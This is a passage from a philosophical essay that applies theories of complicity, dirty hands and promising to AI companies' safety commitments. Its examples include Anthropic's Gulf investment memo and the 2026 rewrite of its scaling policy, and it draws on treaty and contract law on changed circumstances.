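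**Contribution.** The most important part of this factor is centrality. Lepora and Goodin consider all the ways the wrong might happen, weight each by its probability, and find the share in which the contribution is necessary. Suppose the rival's model would serve an attacker just as well in 80 percent of the ways an attack could succeed, but he needs the company's model in the other 20 percent. The centrality of the company's contribution is then 0.2.

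A company's contribution to a harm can be central to some degree even if a substitute exists. When four marksmen in a firing squad hit a prisoner at the same moment, no single shot was necessary, but each would have been if the other guns had jammed. Similarly, a company's help would become necessary to an attacker if the rival offering the same help added a filter or banned the attacker's account. If the rival's model is free to download, the rival can do neither, so the company's contribution is less central.

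Other parts of the contribution factor reduce the company's blame. Its act is some distance from the attack, because the attacker still has to obtain materials and make many choices. The company had no role in planning the attack. It can also switch the filter back on, but this does little to reduce its blame unless it watches for misuse and is prepared to act on what it finds. If it leaves the filter off after the first serious incident, it contributes more to the next one.

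The company does not share the attacker's purpose, so the shared-purpose factor is zero. Lepora and Goodin still count the company as complicit, because a person can knowingly contribute to harm without wanting it.

The table puts invented numbers into the formula, with badness at 100, shared purpose at zero and contribution equal to centrality alone.

| Situation when the company removes the filter | Responsibility | Contribution | Blame |
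|---|---|---|---|
| No rival has a comparable model | 0.9 | 0.8 | 72 |
| A rival's model would serve attackers in most cases | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18 |
| The same, but the company is close to bankruptcy | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10 |
| A rival's model is free to download and nearly as good | 0.9 | 0.05 | 4.5 |

The replacement argument is still a reason to blame the company less here. The rival's model reduces the company's score from 72 to 18, but 18 is more than the company would score as the sole and fully responsible cause of a harm with a badness of 10. Even a small contribution is therefore serious when the possible harm is mass killing.

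The formula's second term leaves out both contribution and badness. Leaving out contribution makes some sense, since a person who wants an attack to succeed is worse than one who doesn't, however little he helps. But leaving out badness means that sharing a shoplifter's purpose adds as much blame as sharing a mass murderer's. This does not affect the filter case, where the second term is zero, but it is a good reason to treat the scores as a rough guide.

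### Complicity that is right on balance

A company with a positive score may still have made the right decision. Lepora and Goodin wrote with humanitarian work in mind, where an aid agency may have to supply a warlord to reach people who would otherwise starve. They think the agency may be right to do so if there is no other way to achieve the greater good, but that it should admit it is contributing to a wrong rather than deny it because its intentions are pure.

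The company would have a defense of this kind if it could show that removing its filter was the only way to keep a much more dangerous model out of widespread use. It would still have to acknowledge that the removal contributed to misuse, and it would have reason to restore the filter as soon as it could. The debate about dirty hands includes the question of whether a justified wrong also leaves something to atone for.

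### Taking part and setting the pace

Critics can reply that everyone is complicit by this standard. Chip makers, cloud providers and paying customers all knowingly contribute to the AI industry, and so does a careful company that joins it to make it safer. If all of them are complicit, the charge no longer seems serious.

Complicity comes in degrees and can be justified, so calling someone complicit does not by itself condemn them. But judging the companies requires a sharper distinction, because several of them are closely matched and all of them knowingly take part.

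Lepora and Goodin distinguish people who make a plan from people who follow one. A scientist who helps plan a nuclear bomb and another who does a technical job to someone else's specification are both complicit in producing it, but in very different roles. AI companies do not follow a common plan, but some do more than others to determine how fast the industry moves and which precautions it treats as normal. A company sets the pace if it is the first to release a model with a dangerous ability or to drop a safeguard that its competitors still use. It merely takes part if it releases a comparable model later, with safeguards at least as good as those already in use.

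Under the contribution factor, the first company to release a dangerous ability makes a highly central contribution, because attackers have no substitute. The release is also hard to undo, since competitors have learned that the ability is achievable and that customers will pay for it.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about OpenMind, an imaginary company that leads the race to create digital emulations of human brains. Because it leads, OpenMind has a special burden to avoid contributing to an ethically perilous race. If OpenMind and its competitors all defend mistreating the emulations by pointing to one another, they together create the competitive pressure they cite.

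A company can lead in ability while following others in dropping safeguards. In the filter case, the company was following because the rival had gone without a filter first. But if every other developer had already abandoned filters, switching off the company's filter would have removed the only working proof that a leading model can have one and still sell. The last company to keep a safeguard therefore has more influence over the industry's standards than one that drops it while some others still have it.

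Companies that are close together may each claim to be following the others. Outsiders can often check who moved first, because release dates and old versions of policies are usually public. The claim is strongest for a company that really is behind and faces a rival that will go ahead regardless. Even *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes a race to build AI with general human abilities, takes no position on what someone should do if they are certain a rival will race. It adds that nobody is guaranteed to race, and that holding back makes an opponent substantially less likely to do so. The leading company is the least justified in assuming its rivals are certain to go ahead, because they have not yet had to decide whether to follow.

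## Dirty hands and the lesser evil

A company can contribute to a wrong and still make the right decision. The political theorist Michael Walzer argued in *Political Action* (1973) that people in this position are still guilty of the wrong. He called this the problem of dirty hands, after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a Communist leader asks whether anyone can govern innocently. An AI company that accepted this view could admit that it wrongs people by weakening a safeguard, but argue that it had to do so to prevent something worse.

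### Two politicians

One of Walzer's examples is an honest candidate who ought to win an election. To win, he must promise the school construction contracts for the next four years to a corrupt ward boss who can deliver votes. He hesitates because some people support him in the belief that he does not make such deals, and because he suspects that he may want this one for his own sake. Walzer thinks the candidate should make the deal if enough depends on the election, and that we want him to make it because he has scruples about it.

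The stakes are higher in the other example, a version of what people now call the ticking bomb. A politician wins office by promising to end a colonial war, and travels to the colony's capital to negotiate. Rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings there, set to explode within 24 hours. Officials ask him to authorize the torture of a captured rebel leader who probably knows where the bombs are. He gives the order, even though he believes that torture is always wrong and said so angrily during his campaign.

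In Walzer's view, the politician made the right choice and also committed a moral crime. Sadness is not enough, because he has wronged his prisoner, who did not deserve torture whatever the prisoner had done. A soldier who kills in a just war, by contrast, may be sad about it without having done wrong. The politician's willingness to admit his guilt is the only evidence he can offer that he is still a good man. If the police find the bombs, he will be relieved, but Walzer does not think this clears him.

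### Whether an act can be both right and wrong

Some philosophers consider the idea of dirty hands a contradiction. Kai Nielsen called it a "conceptual confusion", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*. On his account, a politician facing two evils should always choose the lesser one, and does nothing wrong by choosing it. The politician will probably feel guilty, but that doesn't mean he is. Nielsen's *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands* (2007) combines a form of consequentialism with an appeal to considered moral judgments.

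Walzer had already answered similar arguments from utilitarians. Some utilitarians hold that moral rules are only guidelines that summarize past experience, so breaking one for a good reason is not wrong. Walzer replies that people do not treat the rules that way. When we break one, we usually offer both a justification, which denies that we did wrong, and an excuse, which admits it. Hamlet offers both when he says that he must be cruel only to be kind. He expects his behavior to do good, but he still calls it cruel.

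Other utilitarians value guilt because it makes people slower to break rules, even if the guilty person has done nothing wrong. Walzer points out that someone who believed this would have no reason to feel guilty, so the useful feeling would fade. He gives the example of a firing squad in which some rifles hold blanks, so nobody knows who fired a real bullet. If the execution is just, the blanks spare the executioners some distress over an act that wasn't wrong. But the blanks won't comfort a man who believes the prisoner is innocent and takes part for some overriding reason.

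These replies describe how conscientious people think about their own conduct, and Nielsen could say that such people are mistaken. Part of the disagreement disappears if we separate what a person should do from what they owe afterward. Someone who must break a pharmacy window to get medicine for a dying stranger should break it and also pay for the glass. *Political compromise and dirty hands* makes a related point that even when politicians strike a bargain responsibly, the people they represent may still have a fair complaint about how they negotiated it. Nielsen could accept such obligations without calling anyone guilty.

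On his view, an AI company that chose the lesser evil would therefore not have to confess to a wrong, but it would still have to show that its choice was the lesser evil, which is usually the hardest part.

### What a company would have to show

Walzer does not list conditions, but his account implies that a plea of dirty hands holds only if the wrong is necessary and proportionate, and the person who commits it has looked for better alternatives and acknowledges the wrong openly. A company would make this plea when it argues that a less careful rival will take the lead if the company holds back, which is one version of the replacement argument.

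The politician's order might save the people in the apartment buildings within hours. A company's departure from its safety commitments must also prevent the worse outcome, but that requires much more to be true. The rival must be close enough to take the lead and careless enough to make that dangerous, and the departure must stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe is 5 percentage points more likely if the careless rival leads, and that dropping a safeguard adds 1 point whoever leads. Dropping it lowers the expected risk only if it has more than a 20 percent chance of keeping the rival from leading. The chance may be lower than that for a company that would probably have stayed among the leaders anyway, as Anthropic and OpenAI did after their delays in 2026.

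A politician who ordered torture without asking whether the police could evacuate the buildings would have a poor excuse. A company likewise has to try less harmful options before it departs from its commitments, including offering its rivals terms, asking governments for a common rule, and releasing a model only to a small group. Anthropic had backed regulation before it dropped its general promise to pause, but it called for a globally coordinated way to pause only afterward, so that call can't show that it had run out of alternatives when it dropped the promise.

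Proportion means that the harm averted must be much greater than the wrong, and that the wrong must be no larger and last no longer than necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walzer later came to think that only a threat to a community's survival could justify dirty hands. His main example was the Allied bombing of German cities. He thought it was justified early in the Second World War, until roughly the end of 1941, because a Nazi victory seemed likely then. He considered the later bombing of German and Japanese cities simply immoral.

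AI companies that warn of human extinction have a weaker claim to meet this standard than the Allies did. A company that drops a safeguard adds to the danger it cites, whereas bombing German cities did not make a Nazi victory more likely. Walzer's justification for the bombing also ended when the emergency did, so a departure prompted by one rival should end once that rival has fallen back or become more careful.

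The company must also be open about what it is doing. METR's demand that a company admit its scaling is no longer safe partly meets this requirement, but Walzer wants an admission of wrongdoing, not only of danger. He wrote that a man who was a politician and nothing else would pretend that his hands were clean. A company comes close to the same pretense if it says only that a rival would have caused the harm anyway.

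Admitting wrongdoing is not enough by itself. Walzer distrusts the leader who tells everyone how much his duty pains him, because such a leader chooses his own penalty. He prefers the model of civil disobedience, in which people openly break a law and accept the punishment. He concedes that there is usually nobody to punish a political leader, but courts can fine a company. A company could also promise in advance to spend the extra profit from a departure on protecting the people it puts at risk, which would make it easier to believe that it had not acted for the money. Few companies are likely to make a plea of dirty hands honestly, because their lawyers would probably warn that victims could use an admission of wrongdoing in court.

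### Whether a private company may make the plea

Walzer singled out politicians for three reasons: they claim to act for us and in our name, they rule over us, and they use violence or the threat of it. He thought other entrepreneurs merely cater to our interests. But he accepted that people can get their hands dirty in private life too, so his account doesn't rule out a company doing so.

Like Walzer's politician, an AI company takes risks with other people's safety, supposedly for the greater good. But the politician's office gives him a duty to protect the people in the apartment buildings. If he keeps his hands clean and lets them die, he has failed at his job. A company's executives owe duties to shareholders, staff and customers, but the public did not appoint them to protect it from a rival's models. A company founded to make AI safer might answer that it took on this duty itself.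 That may be admirable, but announcing a good purpose does not give the company authority over other people.

The company also makes money by departing from its safety commitments. Walzer's politician gains from his wrongdoing too, since success brings him power and glory, so a selfish benefit does not rule out a plea of dirty hands. But voters can remove a politician whose motives they doubt, while the people an AI model endangers cannot vote out the company's managers. Its shareholders may not be able to either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from Anthropic's stock market filing that its founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share.

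De Wijze (2014) observed in *Political Accountability and Moral Pollution* that most writing on dirty hands has paid little attention to the political system in which leaders act. In *Political ethics and public office*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson criticizes conventional accounts of political ethics for the same omission, arguing that leaders in a democracy act for and with citizens. In *Political Ethics*, he adds that the main question about a policy is whether a government could justifiably enforce it as law on citizens who reasonably disagree, rather than whether it is morally right in general.

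People can reasonably disagree about how much danger to accept from a careful company in order to avoid a careless one. An elected government may answer this question badly, but it can hold a public debate first, and voters can punish it afterward. When a company answers it, the people at risk have no part in the decision.

Companies can reply that they are deciding because governments have not, and that a passerby does not need a public mandate to pull a child out of a river. This reply is good in an emergency that leaves no time to ask anyone, but much weaker when a company has prepared a policy change for months. Holden Karnofsky, for example, began pressing for Anthropic's policy rewrite a year before it took effect.

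The reply also supports restraint better than departure. A company needs no one's permission to expose the public to less risk than the law allows, but the absence of a law does not give it the consent of the people it endangers when it exposes them to more risk than it promised. The company may answer that holding back would expose them to the rival's model instead. If it has good evidence for that, it can take the evidence to a government, as Anthropic promised to do under the emergency clause in its first policy. A government that examined the evidence and approved the departure would supply some of the authority the company lacks. Without that approval, the company can still plead dirty hands, but it cannot claim to have acted on the public's behalf.

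### The Gulf investment memo

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made an argument of this kind in a Slack message telling staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The message leaked to WIRED, and *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025) dates it to July 20, 2025. The decision reversed Anthropic's earlier position but did not depart from a safety commitment. In 2024 the company had turned down Saudi money on national security grounds, and Amodei had written that democracies needed to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

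The case also differs from dropping a safeguard because the Gulf governments would be the ones committing any abuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jennifer Rubenstein's proposal to say that aid agencies have "spattered hands" when armed groups exploit their aid, since the agencies do not intend the harm. That description fits Anthropic fairly well as a recipient of Gulf money. But Amodei defended the decision by admitting a moral downside and appealing to competition, so the same four conditions are a fair test of it.

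Amodei acknowledged that the investments would enrich "dictators". "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it," he wrote, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. By calling it a downside, he treated it as a harm to weigh against the benefits, which is closer to Nielsen's view than to Walzer's. He added that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. That principle is easy to reject because almost no business could follow it. His critics could rely on the narrower principle that a company which warns against authoritarian power should not take money from authoritarian governments.

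Amodei argued that Gulf investment was necessary because rivals would have the money and Anthropic would not. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that he put the capital available in the Middle East at $100 billion or more, and thought that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". This describes a large advantage rather than a necessity. The argument also assumes that keeping Anthropic at the frontier prevents something worse, which is the claim that most needs evidence.

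Later figures weaken the case but do not refute it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion on hand. But Amodei could not have known this in 2025, some of the money came from the Gulf, and Anthropic had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power.

Amodei had some support for the claim that Anthropic lacked better alternatives. He described a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained an advantage by growing closer to the Middle East. Kurko reads this as saying that the industry had no common position, while Tangermann, in *So Much for Ethical AI*, reads it as blaming the United States for failing to prevent the race. On either reading, Amodei thought that collective restraint had already failed. Anthropic had also gone without Saudi money the year before. His case would be stronger with a record of what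 Anthropic had proposed to its rivals or the government, and of how much it could have raised elsewhere.

The memo's case is strongest on proportion. Amodei wanted the investments to be narrow and "purely financial", so that investors would gain no leverage over the company. He also opposed building data centers in the region, because he thought it dangerous to give authoritarian governments key AI hardware. But he saw that these limits might erode, and warned that the prospect of future investment could give the investors "some soft power".

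Gulf investments in Anthropic did grow. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) reported in September that Anthropic had named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund as a "significant" investor in a $13 billion round. Anthropic later announced that MGX, Abu Dhabi's technology investment firm, had co-led a $30 billion round that the Qatari fund also joined. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that by November 2026 MGX had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion on its stake. The downside that Amodei admitted, enriching authoritarian rulers, has become large, though none of this shows that either investor has influenced Anthropic's decisions.

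MGX has also invested in OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic could not have kept Gulf money out of the industry by refusing it, which supports Amodei's complaint that the company is at a disadvantage. But money that also goes to less careful rivals does little to put Anthropic ahead of them, and at most helps it keep up.

Amodei was candid with his employees about his reasons, but the public learned of them only through the leak. According to Tangermann, he expected accusations of hypocrisy and a "comms headache". Anthropic later named the Gulf funds when it announced new investment, but naming an investor is not the same as admitting that taking its money does moral harm. Amodei made that admission to his own staff, while most of the harm falls on people who live under the governments he called dictatorships.

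## What the broken promise adds

Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models for the same competitive reasons, but only one had promised to hold back. The last premise of the replacement argument is that the case for release outweighs or cancels that promise. If the case for release cancels the promise, the two companies are in the same position. If it only outweighs the promise, the company that promised may be right to release its model but still owes something to the people it let down.

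### Two accounts of promising

The philosopher Thomas Scanlon explains promises by the expectations they create. His Principle F, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes in full, applies when one person deliberately leads another to expect that he will do something, knowing that she wants assurance and intending to give it. Each must also know that the other understands this. He must then do it unless she releases him or he has a special justification. On this account, a company that publishes a pledge to pause, for readers it knows are worried, has to pause unless competition counts as a special justification.

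Owens (2006) objects in *A simple theory of promising* that expectations cannot explain why a promise demands more than a prediction. Suppose a man tells the organizer of a demonstration that he will probably come, and she keeps a seat for him on the coach. He must be sincere, have good grounds for his prediction, and warn her if he changes his mind. If he promises to come, a warning is not enough, although her interest in knowing whether to keep the seat is the same.

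Owens concludes that a promise gives the other person authority over the act. Someone who promises a friend a lift home gives her the right to decide whether he must drive her. If she asks, he has to drive her even after learning that the walk would do her good. By the same reasoning, a company that promised the public a pause cannot release itself by deciding that the public would be better off without one.

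The legal philosopher Joseph Raz also thinks that a promise gives someone else a claim on the act, and he values the power to make promises because it helps people cooperate. He thinks a promise is both a reason to do the act and a reason to disregard most reasons against it. A company that has pledged to pause should therefore not weigh its lost sales again when the time comes, because the pledge was meant to exclude them. On Raz's account, some reasons can still count against keeping a promise, and the danger that a careless rival will cause a catastrophe could be one of them.

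The accounts also differ over people who never believed the promise. After the 2026 rewrite, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the slightest faith in Anthropic's policy (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). If the wrong lies in disappointed expectations, Yudkowsky has little to complain about. But then a company that broke its word often enough would stop owing anyone anything, which is hard to accept. Owens avoids this result because he holds that a promise can bind even if its recipient doubts that the promiser will keep it.

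### Who could release the company

On both accounts, the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. A company that wants to be released from a safety commitment therefore has to know whom it promised.

Employees have a good claim against a company that breaks its commitments. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance at Cambridge, said that Anthropic had used its commitments to recruit people who were worried about safety. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, agreed that the commitments had played some role. Staff who joined for this reason can give up only their own claim. Those who own shares may also gain if the company goes ahead.

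Customers have a weaker claim to be the people Anthropic made its promise to. In its first policy, Anthropic dealt with their interests separately, by planning to keep existing models available to partners during a pause. The pause was meant to protect everyone a dangerous model might harm, so customers who want a better model cannot waive it.

A government could more plausibly release the company from its promise. In a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its own policy. It had also promised to consult governments before loosening its rules in an emergency, which suggests that it did not expect to make that decision alone. But the British government cannot speak for people in other countries, and a government's silence does not release the company.

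The public has the most at stake, but it cannot meet to accept a promise or to release a company from one. Owens thinks that silence usually counts as acceptance when a promise benefits the person who receives it, so release is the harder problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal that a parent can accept a promise on behalf of a young child because the parent is already responsible for the child. An elected government could perhaps act for its citizens in a similar way, but an AI company could not, because nobody has made it responsible for them.

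Some philosophers think oaths bind people without being owed to anyone in particular. If a public safety commitment is more like an oath, nobody can release the company from it, so the company needs a good enough reason to break its word.

None of these groups released Anthropic from its promise in 2026. Under the 2023 policy, the board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees now elect most of the directors. Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the rewrite only shortly before Anthropic published it. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that a person bound only to himself is not bound, since he can release himself whenever he likes. Anthropic's board can change what the company will do without settling what the company owes to people outside it.

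### Whether Anthropic promised to pause

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. He considered the first version a draft, and he is frustrated that readers treated any loosening as dishonorable. But he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

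The wording of the 2023 policy partly supports him. Anthropic described a framework that would "evolve over time" and included a procedure for changing it. But it expected most changes to be incremental, such as adding a safety level or adjusting a test, and it called its main requirements for the next level of models "difficult, binding constraints". Owens points out that people can state a firm intention without promising anything by adding that they are not promising. Anthropic called its internal forecasts of what its models would be able to do "not hard commitments", but it attached no such words to the pause, so readers had good reason to take the pause more seriously.

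Employees went further in conversation. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast. He also says some told him the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers.

Mowshowitz also reproduces a public exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the critic could not have read the policy, and quoted its commitment to pause. Hubinger now says he meant only that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change. This is a fair reading, because the critic had asked about the conditions. But a reader who wondered whether Anthropic would ever pause could easily have been reassured by his reply.

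Thomas's account carries more weight because he works for the company and prefers the new policy. He wrote that much of the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than Anthropic now takes. He thought this showed poor judgment, including his own. He also pointed out that no version of the policy had made clear what a commitment was.

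How much these impressions matter depends on the theory of promising. On Scanlon's theory, they matter a great deal if Anthropic meant to reassure people. Owens thinks nobody can make a promise by accident. His example is a bridegroom who goes through a real wedding believing it is a rehearsal. The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah disagreed, arguing that a promise is valid if others could reasonably conclude from a person's behavior that he meant to bind himself. Anthropic is not much like the bridegroom, because it chose the word "commit" and had more than two years to correct anyone who read too much into it. The better reading is that Anthropic kept the right to improve its rule but gave people good reason to believe it would not remove the pause.

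Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. He also thinks that, since it was not going to keep them, withdrawing them openly was better than breaking them silently later or rewriting them just before a release. Neither he nor Habryka believes Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and said Anthropic should never have published it. Both hold that even a company that is right to break a promise must answer for having made and broken it.

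Whether open withdrawal was enough depends on whether Anthropic had made a promise or only announced an intention. In an example Owens takes from the legal scholar Charles Fried, a man sells a house, keeps the empty lot next door, and tells the buyer that he intends to build a home there for himself. Several years later he sells the lot to someone who builds a gas station. If he was sincere and made no promise, he has not necessarily wronged the buyer. Similarly, if Anthropic had announced only an intention, a timely warning would have met its obligation. If it made a promise, a warning made the breach less harmful but did not excuse it.

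Anthropic could also have given the warning sooner. According to Thomas, staff could follow early discussions of a policy like the new one starting in January 2025, and they could see drafts close to the final version for at least three months before its release. People who took jobs at Anthropic during that year might have chosen differently if they had known the change was being discussed, even if Anthropic had not yet decided on it.

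Owens, like Scanlon, thinks that someone who carelessly raises a false expectation may have to compensate those who relied on it, so that they are no worse off than if they had never held it. An employee who turned down another job because of the pledge could perhaps make such a claim. Karnofsky says he has seen few specific accounts of who made important decisions because of the policy, and he is right to ask for them. Ruben Bloom, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, recalls that in 2022 Anthropic employees said there was less reason to worry because the company would not push the frontier of AI. Bloom says Anthropic later abandoned this assurance, and the scaling policy replaced it as the case for trusting the company. His account suggests that people used such assurances to defend Anthropic, but not that Bloom lost anything by relying on the policy.

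### Tied to the mast

The image Anthropic's staff used comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and pull the ropes tighter if he begs them to let him go. The ropes would be pointless if he never wanted to escape.

A company likewise gains little by promising a pause it would have chosen anyway. As Ó hÉigeartaigh put it, the whole point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when conditions are unfavorable. The economist Thomas Schelling applied similar reasoning to conflict in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). An army that burns the bridges behind it can no longer retreat, and an enemy who sees this may decide not to attack.

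The assurance game from the section on rivals' reactions shows how unreliable a commitment can be and still restrain a rival. In that game, a rival holds back only if it is more than two thirds sure that the company will. Suppose the rival thinks there is an even chance that pausing will hurt the company only a little, in which case the company would pause without any commitment. If the company drops its commitment whenever pausing would hurt it a lot, the rival's estimate of the chance of a pause stays at 50 percent, and the rival goes ahead. If the company would keep its word in 60 percent of those cases, the estimate rises to 80 percent (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6), and the rival holds back. In this example, the commitment works if the company would keep it in more than a third of the cases where pausing would hurt it a lot.

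In a second post on the rewrite, Mowshowitz argued that outsiders had valued Anthropic's safety levels because they bound the company to do what it had agreed to do, even if this proved expensive, or at least to admit that it had not. He called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also worried that Anthropic had dropped the measures that kept it able to pause, which in 2023 had included planning its finances for a pause.

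Karnofsky doubts that the threat of a pause made the old policy effective. He credits the policy with pushing Anthropic to build stronger defenses against misuse than it would otherwise have had, mainly because everyone in the company knew that its leaders had publicly adopted the goal. He expects embarrassment and poor performance reviews to enforce the new safety goals too. This is good evidence that a public goal can change how a company works. But Anthropic could build those defenses without stopping development, so they are little evidence of whether embarrassment would be enough when a goal threatened the company's lead.

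### When keeping a promise would do harm

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates asks whether a man should return weapons he borrowed from a friend if the friend has since gone mad. Nearly everyone agrees that he should not. It can similarly be wrong to keep a safety commitment if keeping it would put the public in more danger than breaking it.

Karnofsky is concerned that the field changes too quickly for anyone to write good rules years ahead. He gives a modest example from Anthropic. The old policy led the company to concentrate on preventing theft of its models' weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He worries that this drew effort away from many ordinary security improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks.

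The example supports changing a security rule that protects people badly. It does not show that a pause would have harmed anyone. A company could show that only with the evidence about rivals that the earlier premises require. A company can also try to replace a harmful rule instead of breaking it, by asking governments or outside experts to agree to a better one before the old rule applies.

Owens discusses a smoker who asks the only tobacconist in town to promise never to sell him cigarettes again, even if he later begs for them. When the smoker comes back begging, it is hard to say whether the tobacconist would wrong him by giving in, because his earlier and later selves want different things. Ulysses is an easier case because he knew in advance that the Sirens' song would distort his judgment, so his crew had good reason to follow his earlier orders.

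A company that changes its mind may be like Ulysses asking to be untied, or it may have learned something. Its reasons can help show which. A discovery that a test measures danger poorly would matter even if the company had no competitors. But the prospect of losing customers during a pause is the kind of pressure the commitment was meant to withstand. There is a further reason to hold a company to its earlier decision, which is that a smoker who gives in mainly harms himself, while a company that gives in endangers other people.

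### Changed circumstances in law

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets a strict standard for when a change in circumstances releases a state from a treaty. The state may withdraw only if the change is fundamental, the parties did not foresee it, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do under the treaty. A state cannot use this rule if it caused the change by breaching its own obligations.

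Hungary argued that changed circumstances entitled it to end a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia, under which the two countries were to build dams on the Danube. It cited the political upheaval in Eastern Europe, the project's declining profitability and new environmental knowledge. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997 because the changes had not radically transformed Hungary's obligations, and the parties could have expected environmental knowledge to advance.

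Article 60 allows states, in some cases, to suspend or end a treaty that another party has seriously violated. An AI company might treat a rival's carelessness as a similar breach, but Anthropic's rivals had promised it nothing in return for its policy. Article 60 also excludes provisions that protect people under humanitarian treaties. Even if the enemy abuses prisoners, an army may not abuse the prisoners it holds, since they are not to blame for what their own side does. Likewise, the people whom a safety commitment protects are not to blame for what a company's rivals do.

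Some treaties allow members to withdraw. A country may leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state what the events are. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 but suspended its withdrawal that June after talks with the United States, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The notice period gave other governments time to negotiate in 1993, but it could not stop a country that was determined to leave.

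American contract law may excuse a party if an event makes performance impracticable and both sides had assumed that the event would not happen. Higher cost alone is not enough. In *Transatlantic Financing Corp. v. United States* (1966), a shipping company had agreed to carry wheat from Texas to Iran. The Suez Canal closed during the voyage, so the ship had to go around Africa. The detour added about $44,000 in costs, or 14 percent of the contract price of about $306,000. The company argued that the closure had ended the contract and entitled it to more money. A federal appeals court disagreed, partly because both parties had probably known when they made the contract that the canal was at risk. The court also cautioned that foreseeing a risk does not prove that a party agreed to bear it.

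Under all these rules, a risk that a party foresaw will rarely release it from an agreement unless the agreement includes an exception for that risk. Hobbes explained why in the seventeenth century. He thought that, without a government to enforce agreements, a reasonable suspicion that the other side would not perform could void an agreement, but only if the suspicion came from something that happened after the agreement was made, because a fear that did not stop someone from promising should not stop him from performing. A party that knows of a risk can ask for an exception at the start, and if it does not, others will plan as if it has accepted the risk.

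### Rivalry as a foreseen risk

Anthropic clearly foresaw competition in 2023, because it refused to let rivals' models lower its standards and chose a narrower escape clause than METR had recommended. It also foresaw that its safeguards might require research breakthroughs. Under the test that the legal rules share, neither ordinary competition nor the difficulty of developing the safeguards released Anthropic from its first policy.

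The case is less clear for people who relied on the policy after October 2024, when Anthropic broadened its exception to cover careless rivals. They could see that the commitment depended partly on what others did. But the exception applied only if a rival behaved dangerously, and in 2026 Anthropic did not invoke it but instead removed the general commitment to pause, including for cases where Anthropic reached a threshold first.

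Political change comes closer to an unforeseen circumstance. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, said the company had misjudged how favorable conditions would be for policy and coordination by 2026. For this to be an excuse under a rule like Article 62, Anthropic would have to show that favorable politics had been an essential basis of its commitment. It did not say so in 2023, and it told the British government that it was adopting the policy unilaterally. Karnofsky also gives politics a smaller role. He says the poor prospects for regulation were not new and that he mainly wanted to correct design flaws. Those flaws are a better reason to revise the policy, but they support clearer tests and more achievable safeguards more than they support removing the pause.

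OpenAI is in a stronger position because it wrote an exception for rivals into its 2025 framework. Using it under the stated conditions would not break any promise in that framework. Google DeepMind would be even harder to accuse of breaking a promise, because it said that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on what others did. For the same reason, its framework gives the public much less to rely on.

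The legal comparison is limited because the parties to a treaty or contract usually each give something, while Anthropic published its policy without asking for anything in return and kept a procedure for amending it. American courts generally do not enforce a promise given for nothing in return, although they may if someone was harmed by relying on it and the person who made it should have expected that reliance. The treaty and contract rules therefore help in judging what counts as a fair excuse, but they do not show that Anthropic broke the law.

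They also suggest how a company should withdraw. Anthropic explained its reasons at length, as a country leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty must, but its new policy took effect the day it was published. In practice, people had more warning, because more than eight months passed before Anthropic reported meeting its threshold for automated research. During that time, employees could leave and governments could prepare their own rules, but nobody outside the company could hold it to the old promise.

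## How outsiders could check the justification

A company that departs from a safety commitment because of its rivals usually knows more about its case than anyone else, and it also has the most to gain from being believed. To check the justification, outsiders have to find out what the rivals can do and how safely they do it, what the company's departure adds to the risk, which alternatives the company tried, and whether it had its reason before it made the commercial decision.

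### What is public, secret and unknown

Only part of this evidence is public, and some of it does not exist even inside the company.

| Claim to check | Public | Secret | Unknown even to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rivals can do, and when | Tests of released models | Unreleased models and launch plans | How rivals will react |
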